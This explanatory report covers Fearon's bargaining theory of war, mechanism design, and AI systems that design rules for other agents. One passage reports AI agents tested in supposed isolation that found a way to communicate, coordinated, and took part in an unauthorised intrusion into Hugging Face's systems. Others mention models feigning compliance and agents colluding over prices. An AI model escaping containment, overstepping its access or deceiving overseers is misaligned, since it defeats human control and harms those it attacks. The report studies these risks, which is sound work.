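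An example simpler than Fearon's model shows the effect. States A and B can agree on a treaty that gives A 3 a year and B 1, or on one that gives A 1 and B 3, and neither gets anything until they agree. B can accept the treaty that is worse for it now, or hold out for a year and accept it then if A has not given in. With d as in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, and a round lasting a year, holding out is better for B if the chance that A gives in is more than (1/d − 1)/2. That threshold is 50 percent when d is 0.5, but only about 6 percent when d is 0.9. A has the same incentive, so two patient states can both hold out and lose years of benefits. Fearon thought this explained the arms competition of the early Cold War better than the older theory did.

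*Cooperation, Conflict, and the Costs of Anarchy* (Fearon, 2018) models states that arm to deter attack and to gain influence over disputed issues. Arming can be costly even when it keeps the peace, and this cost makes the status quo less attractive, so each side has to do more to deter the other. In the first example above, peace is worth 0.2 more than war to the two sides together. If deterrence cost them more than 0.2, and a war would end the need for it, there would be no bargaining range left.

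### Play or design?

The sorting of these failures below, by the two problems in the talk, is this report's inference and was not made by Fearon or by Dafoe and colleagues. It counts anything that alters the players' options, information or payoffs as changing the game.

| Failure | What players can do in the existing game | What would change the game |
|---|---|---|
| Private information | Send a costly signal | Inspections, secure data sharing, a mediator |
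| Commitment problem | Rely on reputation, if they already expect to meet again | Enforceable contracts, trusted hardware |
| Indivisible stakes | Draw lots, take turns or pay compensation | A way to hold the loser to the result |
| Holding out for better terms | Settle on one of the available deals | A deadline or binding arbitration |

Most of the remedies that Dafoe and colleagues propose belong in the right-hand column, and the worked examples suggest why. If players ignore threats and promises that no one would carry out, the commitment example has only one equilibrium outcome, and so does the private-information example when w is above one half. The first outcome is war and the second carries a risk of war, so the players can't do better by selecting a different equilibrium. The dispute over treaty terms, by contrast, is a matter of game play, because several good agreements are already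 available.

This gives some support to the conjecture, which Dafoe and colleagues attribute to Fearon, that changing the game is the more important problem. It also suggests that changing the game is harder because A and B would have to agree on the new rules, and a strong A that gains nothing from inspection may refuse it.

### Error, emotion and leaders' interests

Real leaders misjudge, get angry and pursue their own interests, which a theory of rational states leaves out. If A's leader bears none of the costs of war and expects a personal benefit worth 0.3 from it, the leader values war at 0.9. B will concede at most 0.7, so no deal is possible. At the start of the 1995 article, Fearon set aside both irrational leaders and leaders who enjoy the benefits of war while soldiers and citizens suffer its costs, though he said he considered the second group very important in practice. He argued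 that nobody can test rational explanations against the alternatives until it is clear what the rational explanations are.

AI researchers have a better defence of Fearon's theory, which is that it explains conflicts that better advice alone would not prevent. Dafoe and colleagues suggest that trusted AI advisers could help people understand the consequences of their actions, which should prevent some wars caused by error. But A and B in the examples already calculate perfectly, and they can still end up fighting. The theory is less reliable as a prediction of how AI systems will behave because, as the Center on Long-Term Risk warns, they may follow learned rules of thumb that don't resemble rational choice.

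The theory also has gaps even if its assumptions are accepted. Powell objected that private information explains long wars poorly, and he favoured commitment problems instead. Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007) replied that the commitment theory, as it stood, did not explain how fighting could solve the problem that started the war. In *War Is in the Error Term*, the political scientist Erik Gartzke argued that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, so whether a particular crisis ends in war is close to random. This is a bigger limitation for historians than for designers, because removing a necessary condition would be enough to prevent a war between rational states.

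## Designing the rules, and whether AI can do it

Fearon's second problem is mechanism design, in which a social planner looks for rules that lead self-interested people to a good collective result. *Deep mechanism design* (Tacchetti, Koster and colleagues, 2025) explains that this is hard because the planner doesn't know what people want, and they can lie about it.

### A penalty for defecting

In the Prisoner's Dilemma above, a player gains 0.5 by defecting, whatever the other player does. Suppose a planner imposes a penalty of 0.6 on anyone who defects.

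| | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 1, 1 | −0.5, 0.9 |
| Defect | 0.9, −0.5 | −0.6, −0.6 |

Against a cooperator, a player now gets 1 by cooperating and 0.9 by defecting. Against a defector, a player loses 0.5 by cooperating and 0.6 by defecting. Cooperation is better in both cases, as it would be with any guaranteed penalty above 0.5. Both players cooperate, each gets 1, and neither is penalized.

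The example assumes that the enforcer makes no mistakes. If the enforcer catches only one defector in four, the penalty has to exceed 2. If the enforcer also punishes one cooperator in ten by mistake, defecting raises the risk of punishment by only 15 percentage points, so the penalty has to exceed 3.3, and cooperators lose about 0.33 each on average. The planner also has to know the payoffs, since a penalty of 0.6 won't deter players who actually gain 0.8 by defecting.

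Well-chosen rules can sometimes get people to reveal information the planner lacks. For example, in a sealed-bid auction where the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid, a buyer who values the item at 10 should bid 10. Bidding 12 changes the result only if the best rival bid is between 10 and 12, and then the buyer pays more than the item is worth to them. Bidding 8 changes it only if the best rival bid is between 8 and 10, and then the buyer loses an item they could have bought for less than 10.

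The planner's own motives are a separate difficulty. Two players who would otherwise get 0 would accept an enforcer who took 0.9 from each of them, because each would still keep 0.1. The enforcer would get 1.8 of the 2 that cooperation produces.

The state of nature arguments that Fearon mentions cover both the need for an enforcer and the danger of one. Hobbes argued that agreements give people no security unless a common power enforces them, so people have reason to submit to a sovereign. John Locke later objected that people would be foolish to escape the danger from their neighbours by submitting to a ruler with unlimited power. A planner who follows Hobbes has solved the Prisoner's Dilemma but still has to limit what the enforcer can take.

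### Is design the harder problem?

Dafoe and colleagues report Fearon's conjecture that design is harder and more important than play, but don't give his reasons. One good reason is that there is no limit to the possible rules. A player in the Prisoner's Dilemma has two options, while a planner can choose any penalty, and can also reward cooperation, publish players' records or let them pick their partners. Even narrow design problems quickly become difficult. According to Tacchetti and colleagues, economists worked out the most profitable auction for a single item more than 40 years ago, but have only partly solved the case of two bidders and two items.

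People also disagree about what the rules should achieve. A planner who maximises the total and one who looks after the worst-off will often choose different rules, as the agents with different standards of fairness did. Voting doesn't solve this. Dafoe and colleagues cite Arrow's theorem, by which no voting rule can, in general, satisfy a short list of reasonable conditions without making one voter a dictator.

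Finally, choosing the rules is itself a game with winners and losers. At the one-lane bridge, eastbound and westbound drivers would each want the rule that lets them go first and would have reason to hold out for it, as states do in Fearon's account of bargaining over a treaty.

These points don't make design harder in every case. For a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma, a few lines of arithmetic are enough to find a penalty that leads players to cooperate, which skilful play alone can't do. The evidence that rules matter is stronger. *Artificial Institutions* (2026) describes simulated markets of language-model agents in which changing only the rules of exchange shifted outcomes about as much as switching between very different families of models.

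### Rules as equilibria

*Endogenous Institutions and Game-theoretic Analysis*, a chapter on how institutions sustain themselves, gives reason to doubt the conjecture's assumption that playing a game and designing one are different problems. On the chapter's account, a rule lasts only if each person finds that following it is best, given what they expect others to do. This includes the people who punish offenders, so the analyst has to ask why they do their job.

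Suppose that punishing a defector lowers the enforcer's payoff by 0.3, and that the players pay the enforcer 0.1 a round until the enforcer lets a defection pass. If d is again the value today of one unit in the next round, the future payments are worth 0.1d/(1 − d). The enforcer will punish only if this exceeds 0.3, which requires d above 0.75. The players also need a reason to keep paying. This larger game has an equilibrium that includes the penalty and another in which nobody pays, punishes or cooperates. A planner who announces the penalty is trying to move everyone from the second equilibrium to the first, which is Fearon's game-play problem again.

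So the line between the two problems depends on how much of the situation the analyst puts inside the game. A town that can rely on its police may treat a fine as a change of rules, but the founders of a state can't, because they have to explain why the police will obey. This weakens the claim that design is a separate problem. It doesn't make design easier, because designers must rule out every scheme that people would have no reason to keep up. The chapter adds that deliberately created rules also need legitimacy, and that societies differ in what they regard as legitimate.

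Anyone who writes rules for AI agents has to account for the rules that the agents may develop themselves. *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* (Törnberg, 2026) describes how about 1,200 AI agents, which OpenAI was testing in supposed isolation, found a way to communicate in July 2026. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, developed conventions and divided up the work. About 700 of them then took part in an unauthorised intrusion into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face.

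### AI as social planner

Fearon asked about an "AI of constitutional design", meaning an AI that writes rules for others. The phrase is easy to confuse with constitutional AI, a training method in which people write a constitution of principles and the model learns by using it to criticise its own answers.

Researchers had already begun to build such systems. In 2002, Conitzer, one of the workshop's organisers, and Tuomas Sandholm formalised automated mechanism design, the search for good rules by computer. In *The AI Economist* (April 2020, eight months before the talk), Zheng, Trott and colleagues trained an AI planner to set income taxes. The taxpayers were AI agents that gathered wood and stone, traded and built houses in a simulated world. They learned to respond to the taxes while the planner learned to set them. The planner scored 16 percent higher than the Saez framework, a leading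 formula from economic theory, on a measure that combined equality and productivity. It taxed the highest incomes more and gave larger subsidies to the lowest. It also remained effective when the agents learned to avoid tax by shifting income between periods.

With human participants, the planner's policy only roughly matched the Saez framework on the same measure, though it did better on a measure that gave more weight to the poor. Rules that work on simulated people may therefore lose some of their advantage on real people.

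In *Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI*, Koster, Balaguer and colleagues (2022) addressed this by training their planner on imitations of human players. Four people each decided how many coins to put into a joint fund, which grew by 60 percent. One player started each round with 10 coins and the others with between 2 and 10. If the fund was shared equally, each coin returned only 0.4 coins to its contributor, so players earned more by keeping their coins. The planner had to find a way of sharing the fund that players would vote for.

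People played under the AI's rule and a rival rule and then voted. The AI's rule won 66.2 percent of votes against equal shares and 60.8 percent against paying players in proportion to what they put in. It won 54.5 percent against paying them according to the fraction of their coins they put in, but had no reliable lead over this rival when starting wealth was most unequal. Against trained human referees, it won 63.3 percent. The AI's rule compensated players for starting with less but returned almost nothing to anyone who contributed less than about half of their coins. A version trained on rational players instead of imitations of people won 42.8 percent of votes against the original. Koster and colleagues cite the agenda paper but not Fearon.

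In a related project, *Scaffolding cooperation in human groups with deep reinforcement learning*, McKee, Tacchetti and colleagues (2023) trained an AI planner to influence who plays with whom by recommending that group members make or break links. Groups advised by the planner finished with a cooperation rate of 77.7 percent, compared with 42.8 percent in groups with fixed links. The planner's strategy was to win defectors over, whereas earlier strategies had kept them apart from cooperators.

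The strongest test with people is *Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour* (Koster, Pîslar and colleagues, 2025), in which an AI handed out resources from a common pool to four players, who could keep them or return some. Whatever they returned grew by 40 percent, up to the pool's maximum size. With 640 participants in all, the AI produced a surplus about 150 percent above that of the best simple rule, which gave more to players who had returned more. Under that rule, 60 percent of games lasted to the final round, but never with all four players still active. Under the AI, 65 percent lasted, just over half of them with all four still active. The AI cut off players who returned too little, usually only briefly, and was more generous when the pool was full.

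The researchers then wrote a simpler rule based on what the AI had done. It worked equally well and was more popular with the players. This is an encouraging model for constitutional design, because people can debate and amend a rule they understand.

### Written constitutions for AI agents

By 2026, researchers were using language models to write rules in plain English for other AI agents. In *Evolving Interpretable Constitutions for Multi-Agent Coordination*, Kumar, Saito and colleagues (2026) put six agents in two teams on a small grid, where they gathered materials for building projects. Every ten turns, the agent that had contributed least was eliminated. A language model revised the agents' constitution over thirty rounds, and the best versions were kept. The final constitution scored 0.556 out of a possible score of about 0.6. One that Claude 4.5 Opus wrote in a single attempt scored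 0.332, and a human-written one scored 0.249. The human version had three broad principles, so this is a weak test of what people could write after the same thirty rounds of revision. The winning rules were concrete, such as telling agents to deposit materials immediately.

*Internal vs. External* (Niranjani, Kumar and Tan, 2026) compared this method with letting the agents propose and vote on their own rules. In a game similar to the joint fund, where contributions grew by 50 percent, the evolved rules scored 0.472 and the agents' own rules 0.376. The evolved rules were to contribute everything and to pay to punish those who didn't. In thirty runs, the voting agents never proposed this kind of punishment. They proposed penalties for low contributions but relied on voluntary compliance.

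The researchers then changed the game so that contributions shrank by a quarter. Cooperation now destroyed value, but the evolved constitution still required it. It scored 0.477, worse than both the agents' own rules (0.536) and no constitution. The comparison is slightly unfair because the researchers did not rerun the search on the new game. Still, the result is a good argument for including an amendment procedure in any constitution. The paper does not cite Fearon.

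| Work | What the AI designed | How success was judged | What people fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zheng and colleagues | Tax rates | Formula for equality and productivity | Tax brackets and the formula |
| Koster and colleagues, 2022 | Shares of a joint fund | Players' votes | The game and majority voting |
| Koster and colleagues, 2025 | Handouts from a common pool | Total that players kept | The pool's growth and the goal |
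| Kumar and colleagues | Written rules | Score for output, survival and lack of conflict | The world and the score's weights |
| Niranjani and colleagues | Written rules | The same score | The games, voting procedure and weights |

In every case, people decided what counted as success. Democratic AI came closest to handing over that decision, but the decision went to the players, and the researchers had already chosen majority voting. The researchers acknowledge that a majority could use such a system against a minority, and they reject "AI government".

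Törnberg uses the political scientist Elinor Ostrom's distinction between the operational rules of everyday life and constitutional rules, which determine who has authority to make the other rules. In these terms, AI has designed operational rules, some of them very good, but not yet a constitution. Törnberg wants people to keep authority over the aims and the acceptable risks, and to be accountable for how they use it. He proposes testing different rules on matched populations of AI agents, starting with a scientific journal for the agents.

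### Better rules or better motives

Even a skilled designer may be limited by the fact that no rule can distinguish every situation. A fishing quota that must be the same in good and bad years, for example, will be wrong in one of them. In *Mechanism Design Is Not Enough*, Huang, Tharas and colleagues (2026) prove that if the best outcome is not an equilibrium in some of the situations a rule lumps together, self-interested agents will fall short of it under every such rule. Agents who care enough about total welfare can close the gap. The result depends heavily on its assumption, which fails if a designer can observe everything relevant or attach unlimited payments to the right outcome.

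In their experiments, language models played a Prisoner's Dilemma in which they also chose between high and low effort, which no contract could observe. The models negotiated contracts, which a coding agent turned into enforceable software. Models told to maximise their own payoff achieved 38.9 percent of the possible efficiency on average, because they cooperated as the contract required but often with low effort. Models told to maximise the group's payoff achieved 99.9 percent.

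That contrast is less striking than it looks, since the second group had instructions to pursue what the researchers measured. Models with neither instruction achieved 9.2 percent without a contract and 87.3 percent with an enforceable one, so most of their success came from good rules. The models were worse at writing rules for a shared fishery. They often set catch limits far too low, and they renegotiated in only 12.2 percent of the rounds in which a contract was clearly inefficient.

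Huang and colleagues cite Dafoe's work, and their conclusion challenges a field that takes agents' preferences as given. It challenges Fearon less, because he counted preferences among the things a designer might shape. His broad sense of game design therefore includes making agents care about one another.

Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues (2026), in *Institutional AI*, rely on rules instead, arguing that training cannot guarantee an AI's motives because a capable model may pursue its own goals while appearing to comply. They propose a "governance graph", a formal map of who may act, what others can observe, which actions are penalized and how evidence is recorded and reviewed. Rewards and sanctions would then make compliance each agent's best choice, as the penalty does in the Prisoner's Dilemma. The paper is theoretical, though a companion paper applies the idea to AI agents that might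 collude over prices. People would write the rules and AI agents would be subject to them, which reverses the roles in Fearon's question.

The two proposals differ on whether an agent's motives or the rules around it are easier to secure. Huang and colleagues used a prompt to make agents show concern for others, a kind of control that Pierucci and colleagues consider unreliable. But penalties in a governance graph can only apply to behavior that someone can observe, and no one could observe low effort in the experiment. Huang and colleagues also found that a single selfish agent can ruin a cooperative group, so they want agents to be able to verify one another's motives before working together. Verification would itself require an institution, with someone to run the checks and a reason for them to do so honestly.
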